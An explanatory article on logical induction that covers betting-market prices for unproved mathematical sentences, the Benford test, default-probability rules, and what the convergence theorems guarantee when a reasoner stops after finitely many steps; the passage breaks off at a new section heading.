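# Can logical induction be useful after finitely many deduction steps?

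## What is logical induction, and what does it mean to stop after finitely many steps?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no efficient betting strategy make unlimited money from them. The main theorems that follow from this requirement describe what the probabilities do eventually, if the reasoner keeps working forever. Every real reasoner stops after finitely many steps, and it is harder to say what the theory offers in that case.

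### A digit that nobody has computed

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces its subject by asking whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, because nobody has the computing power to work it out. The record calculation reached 314 trillion digits, or about 3 × 10^14, and took a server about 110 days, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*.

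Most people would put the chance that an uncomputed digit of π is a 7 at about 10%, even though the definition of π fixes the digit. Mathematicians suspect that the ten digits turn up equally often in the long run, but nobody has proved it, according to Eurasia Review's *Pi*. The 10% expresses *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, because one has not done the deduction. Enough thinking would settle the digit, whereas no amount of thinking would settle how a coin fell if it landed out of sight.

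Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the 10%. Let φ be the sentence "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". Digits of π are computable, so if φ is true, the axioms of arithmetic prove it, and therefore also prove that 1+1=2 implies φ. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). So Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ), and anyone certain that 1+1=2 must be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives Pr(φ) = 0. Either way, the laws rule out every probability strictly between 0 and 1. A reasoner that fully obeys them must already know every consequence of what it knows, a condition philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

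Several people have proposed versions of a repair in which the law applies only after somebody has proved the implication. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't determine what probability φ should have before then, which was the original question.

The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability has the same problem. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities but together are certain to lose the reasoner money. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities should never allow one. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookie needs only a logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Someone who had secretly computed the digit and found a 7 could buy a bet on φ for 10 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar. Avoiding every such bookie would again require omniscience. Logical induction still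 uses betting, but it requires the reasoner to avoid only bookies who have limited computing power and can go on winning without limit.

### Deduction, prices and traders

A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of proved sentences, D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 ⊆ …, where D_n contains everything proved by day n. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and lets D_n be the set of all theorems that have a proof of at most n characters. A *day* is a step in this sequence. It has no fixed length, and in the 2016 algorithm the reasoner uses more computing power as the days go on. Theorems with short proofs appear early. If φ is true, it appears on day n, where n is the number of characters in its shortest proof, and nobody knows a proof much shorter than the computation.

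Each day the reasoner also writes down prices. The *price* P_n(φ) of a sentence φ on day n is a rational number between 0 and 1. If P_n(φ) = 0.10, the reasoner will buy or sell a share in φ for 10 cents that day, and the share pays a dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's history of belief is the sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3, …, which Garrabrant and colleagues picture as an enormous spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day.

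The spreadsheet records everything the reasoner believes on day n, before working out anything more, because the line between what someone knows and what they could work out is blurry. For example, most people know that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count when the row of ones is long.

A *trader* is a program that takes the day's number and the prices up to that day, and outputs the shares it would buy or sell at the day's prices. It has to be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n (such as n² or n⁵, but not 2ⁿ). The amounts it trades also have to vary continuously with the prices. This rule is needed for cases such as a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ at any price below 50 cents, and sold it at any price from 50 cents up, would trade at every price. If its purchases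 have to shrink smoothly into sales as the price rises, there is a price in between at which it does not trade, and the reasoner can choose that price.

Logical induction uses *worlds* to value a trader's shares on a day when nobody knows which of them will pay. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. The worlds that count on day n are those that respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence in D_n true. They need not be mathematically possible. For example, the 10^100th digit of π is both 7 and 3 in some of these worlds unless the theorems in D_n rule that out, because showing the contradiction takes a proof. As D_n grows, it rules out more worlds.

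Suppose that on some early day a share of "the 10^100th digit of π is even" costs 20 cents, a share of "the 10^100th digit of π is odd" costs 30 cents, and no theorem connecting the two sentences has appeared yet. A trader buys ten shares of each, for 5 dollars in all. In the worst world, both sentences are false and the trader loses the 5 dollars. In the best world, both are true, the shares pay 20 dollars, and the trader gains 15 dollars. If exactly one is true, the trader gains 5 dollars.

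Then the deductive process outputs the theorem that the digit is even or odd. Every world where both sentences fail disappears, and the trader's worst outcome changes from a loss of 5 dollars to a gain of 5 dollars. Once the theorem that the digit is not both even and odd comes out too, the best outcome is also 5 dollars. The trader has made a certain profit and the digit is as unknown as before. (The share numbers and prices are those of Garrabrant and colleagues, who use two sentences that the axioms never prove individually, although they do prove that at least one is true. The trade pays off in that case as well.)

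### From a profit to exploitation

The trader *exploits* the prices if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible winnings have no upper limit, so a gain of 5 dollars is not yet exploitation. These possible losses and winnings are the net values of everything the trader has bought and sold by day n, in every world consistent with D_n, for every n.

In the simplest example in the 2016 paper, a share of "1+1=2" costs 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the proof arrives on day 9. By day 8 the trader has spent 4 dollars, all of which it would lose in the worst world. From day 9 on, each share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader is 4.50 dollars ahead that day and gains another 50 cents each day after. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss never exceeds 4 dollars while its winnings grow without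 limit.

Now suppose the reasoner corrects the price to a full dollar just after day one million. The trader has made half a million dollars by then and makes nothing more, so by the definition it has not exploited the reasoner. This matters for anyone who plans to stop, because a reasoner can pass the test after being wrong about 1+1=2 for a million days.

A sequence of prices meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a sequence is called a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their proof gives an algorithm, LIA, that simulates a growing collection of traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades earn next to nothing. Limiting traders to polynomial time is partly a matter of convenience. A stricter limit, such as running time proportional to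 n², would give an inductor that runs faster but misses more patterns.

We can expect such prices to reflect good reasoning because a trader could keep making money from any pattern that an efficient program can spot and the prices ignore forever. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and slow to verify. If the market kept pricing these sentences well below a dollar, a trader could keep buying them and collect a dollar for each when its run finished. No trader can make unlimited profits this way against a logical inductor, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach a dollar as n grows, however long the nth run takes. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts certain very late digits of π, the price on day n of "the nth of these digits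 is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Both results guarantee only that prices approach these values as n grows, not that they are close on any particular day.

### What the prices do in the limit

Two theorems say where the prices end up. The convergence theorem is that for every sentence φ the limit

P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ) as n → ∞

exists. So the reasoner eventually makes up its mind, more and more nearly, about every sentence. The idea of the proof is easy to put in numbers. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, forever. A trader with those two thresholds built in could buy a share when it was cheap, sell it when it was dear, and clear at least 20 cents a cycle. It would not need to foresee the swings. It would need to limit its holdings, though. A trader that bought ten shares, then a hundred on the next swing, then a thousand, would profit on every round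 while the amount it could lose grew without bound, and that would not count as exploitation. Holding at most one share at a time fixes this, and trading gradually around the thresholds satisfies the continuity rule.

The second theorem, limit coherence, is that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability exactly. Let Γ be the full theory that the deductive process is working through, such as Peano arithmetic, and assume that it is consistent. Then there is a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with all of Γ such that P_∞(φ) is the probability that φ is true. This comes down to three conditions:

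- If Γ proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1.
- If Γ refutes φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

Each property holds because a trader could profit forever if it failed. For instance, if a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, for a sure gain of about 5 cents per share.

The axioms settle whether the digit of π is a 7, so P_∞(φ) is either 1 or 0. The limit of a logical inductor is therefore logically omniscient, as ordinary probability theory requires from the start, and the sensible-looking 10% can only be a temporary price before the limit. In the limit, only sentences that the axioms never decide can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

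Limit coherence on its own is fairly easy to satisfy. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski has it too, and that it permits absurd behavior at any finite stage. For example, a reasoner could assign 100% probability to both "this program outputs 0 on input 7" and "this program outputs 1 on input 7", keep both probabilities until it could run the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

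### What is left on day n

A reasoner that stops on day n has the theorems in D_n and the price lists P_1 to P_n. It does not have the limiting prices P_∞, and it cannot wait for later prices to see which way a price is heading.

In LIA, each P_n is a finite list of sentences with their prices, and any sentence not on the list has price 0 by convention. This default price doesn't mean the sentence has been refuted. For example, "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" and "the 10^100th digit of π is not a 7" can both have price 0 on day n because neither is on the list yet.

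For sentences on the list, convergence means that for each sentence φ and margin ε, there is a day N after which P_n(φ) stays within ε of P_∞(φ). The theorem guarantees that N exists but doesn't give its value, which can differ from sentence to sentence. Someone who has to stop when the price is 0.10 can't tell from the theorem whether that price is close to its limit, the right interim estimate for a hard digit, or an early mistake like the one about 1+1=2.

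### The authors' own scorecard

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted good reasoning under logical uncertainty to have, and said which ones their algorithm has.

| No. | Desideratum | What it asks for | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities and refine them | Yes |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The beliefs being approximated are logically consistent | Yes |
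| 3 | Approximate coherence | Probabilities roughly respect known logical relations before the proofs arrive | Yes |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Lacking anything better, go by how often similar claims are true | Yes |
| 5 | Calibration | Of the claims at probability p, a fraction of about p are true | Yes |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme beliefs without a basis in proof | Yes |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Nonzero probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes |
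| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, match an idealized (uncomputable) predictor of sequences | Yes |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities that roughly follow Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | Introspection | Knowing what one knows | Yes |
| 11 | Self-trust | Expecting one's later beliefs to be more accurate | Yes |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | No Dutch book in practice | Yes |
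| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in "every x has this property" approaches certainty as the observed examples approach all examples | No |
| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm runs efficiently and is usable in practice | No |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Computing effort goes to the claims that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false | Unclear |
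| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gets credit for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

"Logical Induction" presents an algorithm designed to meet only desiderata 1 and 12, then proves that 2 through 11 follow. This is the best evidence that the criterion captures something important. No algorithm could meet all seventeen, because 1, 2 and 13 cannot all be met together.

*Logical Induction* acknowledges that some of the "yes" entries are open to disagreement, since the algorithm may meet them only asymptotically, or with errors that shrink slowly. Number 3, approximate coherence, is the most telling for a reasoner that stops. The paper asks for it because coherence in the limit is not enough, and a limited reasoner needs something at finite times. It then proves that in any efficiently listed sequence of related sentences, violations of coherence eventually shrink toward zero.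 That is far better than waiting for the proofs, but it is still a result about the long run.

They conclude that the algorithm gives a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of logical uncertainty. It uses its resources inefficiently, and its good properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically with poor convergence bounds. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account that lists only the twelve desiderata the theory meets. It adds that the mechanism by which the probabilities change is not very transparent. Because LIA fails number 15, a reasoner that cares about one digit of π cannot direct LIA's computation toward that digit and has to use whatever price the digit has on the day it stops.

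## Why not give every unproved sentence a default probability until it is settled?

LIA spends an enormous amount of computation on prices that may still be far from their limits when the reasoner stops. A much simpler rule gives every unsettled sentence the same fixed probability c and leaves it there until deduction reaches the sentence:

- P_n(φ) = 1 if φ is in D_n
- P_n(φ) = 0 if "not φ" is in D_n
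- P_n(φ) = c otherwise

This *default rule* is computable and adds little work to the deduction, because assigning a probability to a sentence only requires searching D_n. It is eventually right about every sentence that deduction settles, including every claim about the output of a program that halts. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the version with c = 0 in *Logical Induction* to show that a reasoner can end up certain of all the theorems, and of nothing else, without doing anything clever.

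*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a post on the forum LessWrong, seriously proposes a default probability. It describes a robot that gets a cookie if it can name the last digit of the trillionth prime number within ten seconds. That isn't enough time to work out the answer, but guessing is better than not answering. The robot starts by assigning a probability of 1/2 to everything, which takes almost no time, and spends the remaining time proving things.

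One objection is that, for any unsettled sentence, a default rule gives the same probability as a reasoner that has done no deduction. Suppose the default is c, and a proof settling a claim about some digit of π arrives on day 1,000,001. The reasoner's probability for that claim is c on day 0 and still c on day 1,000,000. If it has to stop before the proof arrives, its deductions will not have improved its estimate for that claim. It does have the theorems in D_n, but it would have those under any other rule too. How serious this objection is depends on which default the reasoner uses and on whether its deductions could have given it any information about the claim.

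### A probability of 1/2 for everything

Suppose A and B are unsettled sentences, such as claims about two distant digits of π. Either both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is. Each of these four combinations is also an unsettled sentence, so with a default probability of 1/2, a share that pays 1 dollar if the combination is true costs 50 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects 2 dollars. Exactly one combination is true, so the trader pays out 1 dollar and keeps the other.

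The trader is sure of this profit even on day 1, before any proof arrives. Worlds have to respect the meanings of "and" and "not", so exactly one of the four combinations is true in every world. The trader can also repeat the trade every day with new sentences. If D_n contains the theorems with proofs of at most n characters, any sentence longer than n characters is unsettled on day n, because a proof ends with the sentence it proves. The trader therefore gains a dollar a day forever without risking a loss, which is the simplest form of exploitation.

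No other single number avoids the problem. Shares in φ and "not φ" together always pay exactly 1 dollar, so c would have to be 1/2. The four combinations together also pay exactly 1 dollar, so c would have to be 1/4. With c = 0, a trader gets φ and "not φ" for free and collects a dollar. (LIA also gives a price of 0 to sentences that aren't on its list, but once LIA starts simulating a trader, the sentences that trader wants to trade go on the list.)

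### Equal weight on every truth assignment

A reasoner can avoid this loss by spreading its belief over truth assignments instead of sentences. A and B have four assignments, one for each combination of true and false. The reasoner gives each assignment a weight of 1/4 and sets the price of any sentence, in dollars, to the total weight of the assignments that make it true. A and B still cost 50 cents each, but the four combinations now cost 25 cents each, or 1 dollar together, so the trader gains nothing by selling them. Whenever the theorems in D_n rule out an assignment, the reasoner drops it and shares the weight equally among the rest.

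Once the robot starts proving theorems, the LessWrong proposal in effect gives every unproved sentence a default probability until it is settled. It uses the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the probabilities that add the least information to what has been proved. Another forum post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, lists a more general version among the usual approaches to the subject, in which one considers only a finite set of sentences or deductive rules and assumes logical omniscience about those.

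No set of trades on a single day can guarantee a profit at these prices. Each share's price is its average payoff over the remaining assignments, so a trader's average gain over those assignments is zero, and a trader that gains in some of them must lose in others.

A reasoner that uses equal weights also makes some use of theorems that don't settle the sentence in question. The LessWrong post gives the example of a reasoner that learns, one theorem at a time, that exactly one of three sentences A, B and C is true.

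| Newest theorem | Assignments left | Those with A true | Price of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The last theorem doesn't mention A, but it still changes A's probability, so the zero-bound complaint is weaker here than it was against a flat 1/2. But another theorem can also lower the probability of the right answer, a possibility that readers are asked to consider in an exercise in the post. In the table, if A is the true sentence, the second and third theorems lower its probability from 57% to 25%.

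For the trillionth prime, the robot has ten sentences, one for each possible last digit, and 2^10 = 1,024 truth assignments. Proving that at least one sentence is true removes one assignment, so the weight of each remaining assignment rises from 1/1,024 to 1/1,023. Proving that no two are both true leaves ten assignments, so each digit gets a probability of 10%. Once the robot proves that a large prime can't end in an even digit or a 5, it gives 25% to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9, which is a sensible estimate after ten seconds. The same reasoning gives 10% to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". Most people would agree, and a logical inductor's prices for such digits also approach 10%.

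However, the rule now takes a lot of computation. The number of assignments doubles with every sentence, so 300 sentences have about 2 × 10^90 of them, and nobody knows a method that counts the remaining ones efficiently in every case. In the LessWrong post, the robot tracks which sentences its theorems have linked to the one it is assessing, and ignores the others. This helps only while the number of linked sentences stays small.

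Equal weights can also give a badly wrong probability to a sentence whose truth is easy to guess. An example is again the slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though there is no general proof that it does. For an input that nobody has run yet, there are 100 sentences from "the output is 0" to "the output is 99". It is easy to prove that no two of them are both true, which leaves 101 assignments of truth values, one for each of the 100 outputs and one in which the output is something else. "The output is 0, 1 or 2" is true in three of these, so its probability is 3/101, or about 3%. This stays the same even if the reasoner has seen the program output 0, 1 or 2 on a million other inputs, because those results don't rule out any of the 101 assignments for this one. A logical inductor would eventually give such sentences probabilities close to 100%.

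### The Benford test

Equal weights can do badly even on answers that look as random as those for π, if some answers come up more often than others. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a test with answers of this kind. It uses the numbers 3 ↑ 3, 3 ↑↑ 3, 3 ↑↑↑ 3 and so on, with one more arrow each time. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3 ↑ 3 = 3³ = 27, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3 ↑↑ 3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and 3 ↑↑↑ 3 is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The first number begins with a 2 and the second with a 7, but probably nobody will ever know what the third begins with.

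Every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so the digit d comes first with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. This happens because 3^k begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log10(3) is less than log10(2), or about 0.301, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows. The pattern appears early, with six of the first twenty powers of 3 beginning with a 1.

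So the reasonable quick estimate of the probability that the nth number in the sequence begins with a 1 is about 30.1%. A program passes the *Benford test* if it stays within a set limit on running time and the probability it assigns to this claim approaches log10(2) as n grows. Nobody has proved that this sequence of powers follows Benford's law. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a conference version of the same work, points out that the missing proof isn't very important, since any sequence that grows fast enough and follows the law could be used instead.

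Equal weights fail the test. It is easy to prove that a first digit is one of nine, so each of the nine sentences gets 1/9, or about 11.1%. Including in D_n the theorem that powers of 3 follow Benford's law doesn't change these probabilities, because a theorem about long-run frequencies doesn't rule out any first digit for any one number. Knowing the first digits of thousands of smaller powers doesn't change them either. Each probability stays at 11.1% until someone finishes the calculation, so the zero-bound complaint applies again in full.

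*Scoring rules* measure how much accuracy this loses. The log score gives a penalty of −ln(q), measured in nats, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who says 11.1% gets a penalty of ln(9) ≈ 2.20 nats when the number begins with a 1 and −ln(8/9) ≈ 0.12 nats when it doesn't. The Brier score's penalty is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If 30.1% of the sentences are true, the average penalties are as follows.

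| Probability for "the first digit is a 1" | Log score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30.1% | 0.612 | 0.210 |
| 11.1% (equal weights) | 0.744 | 0.246 |
| 50% (flat default) | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The equal-weights forecaster therefore loses about 0.13 nats per sentence, or 0.036 on the Brier score, relative to the forecaster who says 30.1%. Over 100 sentences the log-score loss comes to about 13.2 nats, so the forecaster who says 30.1% will typically have given the actual run of answers about 540,000 times as much probability (e^13.2). On the log score, equal weights even do worse here than the flat 1/2 they were supposed to improve on. Although equal weights are 19 percentage points too low and the flat default is 20 points too high, the log score heavily penalizes low probabilities for things that happen fairly often.

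A trader can profit from the same error. It buys a share in "the first digit is a 1" for 11 cents, waits until the digit is known, and then buys a share in a later sentence of the sequence. If no efficient program can predict the digits, the shares pay 30 cents on average, so the trader gains about 19 cents per share. It never has more than one share outstanding, so its possible losses stay bounded while its winnings grow. The waits between purchases are extremely long, but the definition of exploitation doesn't limit them.

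### The argument against coherence in the limit

Each of the Benford sentences is about a computation that finishes, so a reasoner using either default eventually gets each sentence right. If we judge the reasoner only by its final probabilities, we have no reason to object to a default of 11%, or even 99%. In the two years before *Logical Induction*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this to argue that coherence in the limit is too weak a goal.

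Garrabrant and colleagues argue from how often similar questions have turned out to be true. If 25% of the answers in a class of questions have been yes, about 25% seems right as a quick probability for another question from that class. Yet the probability of each individual question goes to 0 or 1 in the limit, so the 25% does not affect the limit. The practical problem is therefore more than approaching a logically omniscient distribution as quickly as possible, although several earlier proposals described probabilities that approach one. Garrabrant and colleagues take a different limit, in which one program with a restricted running time assigns probabilities to later and later sentences in a sequence, instead of following the probability of one sentence over more and more days.

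*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) makes the argument more directly. A scheme for approximating coherent probabilities could give a theorem any probabilities "right up until it proves it", and 1 from then on. If the theorem is about a computation, the probabilities might become reasonable only after someone has run the computation, when they are no longer useful. One of the paper's examples is a reasoner that wants to know which of two programs will be faster on a particular dataset without running both. Requiring every theorem with a proof of length n or less to have probability 1 on day n wouldn't help either, because the default rule already satisfies that requirement and gives no information about sentences with longer proofs.

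*Inductive coherence* is the stronger condition they propose. Its main clause concerns programs that quickly write down three sentences for each n, where the axioms prove that exactly one of the three is true. The day-n prices of the nth three must have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest proofs that exactly one is true grow faster than exponentially in length. A default probability fails this requirement badly. If the proof isn't in D_n and nothing else connects the three sentences, both the flat default and equal weights price each sentence at 1/2, and the total stays at 1.5 as n grows.

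If a program can quickly list an endless sequence of theorems, inductive coherence implies that the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each such sequence has its own day after which these prices stay within a given distance of 1. They describe this as a uniform bound, past which all theorems that are quick to identify start to get high probability. That description is generous, because they don't prove that one day works for all the sequences. They also give no way to calculate the day for any of them.

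The objection to coherence in the limit also applies, in a milder form, to the conditions that replaced it. A program can give silly answers to the first million Benford sentences and still pass the Benford test, an inductively coherent reasoner can use a default for its first million days, and the logical induction criterion allows the default rule up to any fixed day. But these conditions rule out keeping the default forever. So the case against the default is that it never improves on sentences with a learnable pattern. None of these papers shows that a reasoner meeting the stronger conditions beats the default by a particular day.

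### Hacking's relaxation

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed an early version of a rule for limited reasoners that requires Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner knows that A implies B. In an August 2016 draft of *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues group his proposal with later methods by Abram Demski and Paul Christiano. They object that none of these methods determines what the probabilities should be before the implication is known, even when the reasoner suspects it but can't prove it.

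Hacking's relaxed laws leave many probabilities open, as the Benford sentences show. A reasoner who knows that a first digit is one of nine has to choose nine probabilities that add up to 1. The laws permit it to give 11.1% to each, follow Benford's law, or put 99% on the digit 1 and divide the remaining 1% among the others. They do exclude a default of 1/2 for every sentence, at least for a person who knows what "and" and "not" mean. Such a person can see that exactly one of the four combinations of A and B is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1, not 2. The laws give little help beyond that, and a default such as equal weights can satisfy them perfectly.

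In the final paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call Hacking's methods "ultimately unsatisfactory" but say their own approach is similar in spirit. Hacking also wanted to weaken the ban on Dutch books. Logical induction applies the ban only to efficient traders, but this is still stricter than requiring consistency with what one has already proved, because an efficient program can bet on a pattern that nobody has proved.

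### When a default is as good as anything

For some sentences, a constant really is the best that anyone can do quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise in the 2015 paper on the Benford test. An *irreducible pattern* with probability p is an infinite set of sentences, all of them provable or refutable, that a sufficiently fast program can recognize and in which no other such program can find a subset that is true noticeably more or less often than p. To be exact, let W be a program k bits long that picks out some of the sentences, and let r be the fraction of its first m picks that are true. Then for some constant c that is the same for every W and m,

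|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side shrinks just slowly enough that flips of a biased coin would almost surely stay within it. It is looser for longer programs because a long program can contain a list of answers.

If the distant digits of π form an irreducible pattern with p = 1/10, a zero-bound answer of 10% is correct, and a million days of deduction that don't reach the digit itself can't systematically improve on it. Such a reasoner also gives very low probabilities to some true sentences, which is not a flaw. As a commenter points out in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, this has to happen when many statements are mutually exclusive and nothing breaks the symmetry between them. For instance, a block of six distant digits of π has a million possible values, so the true one should get a probability of about one in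 a million.

A default probability works well only if it is the right constant for the class of sentences, and the form of a sentence doesn't reveal that constant. Equal weights work for the ten digits of π, which seem to be equally common, but not for the nine possible first digits of powers of 3, which aren't. A programmer who knows Benford's law could write 0.30103 into the program as the probability that the first digit is 1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this would be an easy way to pass the test, but it wouldn't help with the next class of sentences.

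Their own algorithm finds the constant from sentences that deduction has already settled. Given a new sentence, it searches for a short program that picks out a class containing that sentence, and calculates what fraction of the class's settled members were true. It also checks whether any other short program picks out part of the class with a clearly different frequency. If the class is simple and passes these checks, that fraction becomes the new sentence's probability. They prove that the algorithm's answers approach p on every irreducible pattern, so it passes the Benford test if the Benford sentences form such a pattern.

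The algorithm is far too slow to use. If the programs it considers may run for T(N) steps on the Nth sentence, the algorithm takes on the order of T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N) steps. It also isn't designed to satisfy the laws of probability in the limit, and it isn't clear whether its probabilities converge for sentences that the axioms never decide. Logical induction was the first of these approaches to assign probabilities that both match how often sentences are true and satisfy the laws of probability in the limit.

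The basic idea takes much less computation than the algorithm, though. A reasoner that had worked out only the first twenty powers of 3, and used the frequency of leading 1s among them as its default for all the others, would assign 30%. This takes a few seconds of arithmetic and gives an answer about a tenth of a percentage point below log10(2), even for powers whose first digits nobody will ever compute. Twenty cases won't usually give such a close estimate, since the typical error for a random sample of that size is about 10 percentage points. With 100 cases the typical error is under 5 points, while equal weights are off by 19.

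## What do the convergence theorems say about any particular day?

The main advantage of logical induction over a default probability lies in how it handles theorems that are quick to write down but slow to prove. As with the slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the price of the nth such theorem on day n approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *provability induction*, and they prove a matching result for refutable sentences, whose prices approach 0. In full, the result for theorems is:

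For every efficiently listed sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and every margin ε > 0, there is a day N such that P_n(φ_n) > 1 − ε for every n > N.

N comes after the sequence and the margin, so it can be different for every sequence and every margin. This matters to anyone who plans to stop on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe prices like these as reaching the right value "in a timely manner", but they point out that their definition puts no limit on N and that convergence may take a very long time.

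LIA has no single N that works for all sequences, though one would be much more useful. On any given day, LIA's list of prices is finite, so infinitely many theorems still have price 0. For any proposed N, there is therefore a theorem ψ with price 0 on day N+1. A program that outputs ψ for the number N+1 and "1+1=2" for every other number is efficient and lists only theorems, yet LIA's price for the program's output is wrong on day N+1.

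### Getting ahead of the proofs

Suppose that φ_1 takes 1 day to prove, φ_2 takes 10 days, φ_3 takes 100 days, and so on. By day 1,000 the deductive process has proved only four of the sentences, and it won't prove φ_1000 until day 10^999. But if the N for a 5% margin is less than 1,000, a share of φ_1000 already costs more than 95 cents on day 1,000.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the work of two mathematicians. Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for finding results without rigorous proofs, and G. H. Hardy tried to verify them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

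The prices have to catch up because a trader could otherwise keep buying underpriced theorems, one at a time, and collect a dollar for each when its proof arrived. But these profits can come very slowly. A trader that buys φ_3 on day 3 has to wait until day 100 for the proof. If it then buys φ_100, it has to wait until day 10^99 for its second profit. The argument shows that the underpricing can't go on forever, but not that it ends soon. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that a cleverer trader could exploit the same error faster, but leave the rate as an open question.

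In this example, a default rule prices φ_n at c on day n for every n from 2 onward, because the proof of φ_n is still missing on that day. Setting c = 1 would give the right price for theorems, but the wrong price for a sequence of refutable sentences whose refutations are just as long.

Checking the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice, and logical inductors eventually do well on much later sentences too. If a program can list a sequence efficiently, another can efficiently list only its 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th sentences, and so on. Applying the theorem to this second list shows that the price of sentence number n² on day n also approaches 1. On day 1,000, that is the millionth sentence. Each faster schedule has its own N, however.

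A day's number also depends on how the days are counted. According to a theorem in the forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, we can take an ordinary logical inductor, keep only its prices from days that rapidly get further apart, and renumber those days 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result is a logical inductor that even traders with exponential running time can't exploit. So the same prices can appear on a late day in one logical inductor and a much earlier day in another.

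Good prices also last. The *persistence of knowledge* theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues implies that for every sequence of theorems and every margin, there is a day N such that for every n > N, the price of φ_n is within the margin of 1 on day n and every later day. If N is 1,000 and the reasoner stops on day 5,000, its final prices for φ_1001 through φ_5000 are all within that margin.

A related theorem, *preemptive learning*, also covers sentences that aren't all true or all false. Suppose that for every large n, the price of φ_n will reach at least 10 cents on or after day n. Then the price on day n must eventually stay above 10 cents, to within any fixed margin, but it can fall short on any finite number of days before that.

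The guarantee about calibration is weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence whose first sentence is the claim that a certain very late digit of π is even. The next 10 sentences are all equivalent to the same claim about a second digit, the next 100 to the same claim about a third, the next 1,000 to a fourth, and so on. If nobody can predict these digits, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence. But if the fourth digit is even, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the fifth is odd, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. For sequences like this, the calibration theorem guarantees only that the average price and the fraction of true sentences come close to each other infinitely often. A reasoner might stop during a long stretch in between, when even correct prices look badly calibrated.

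### Overwriting the first N days

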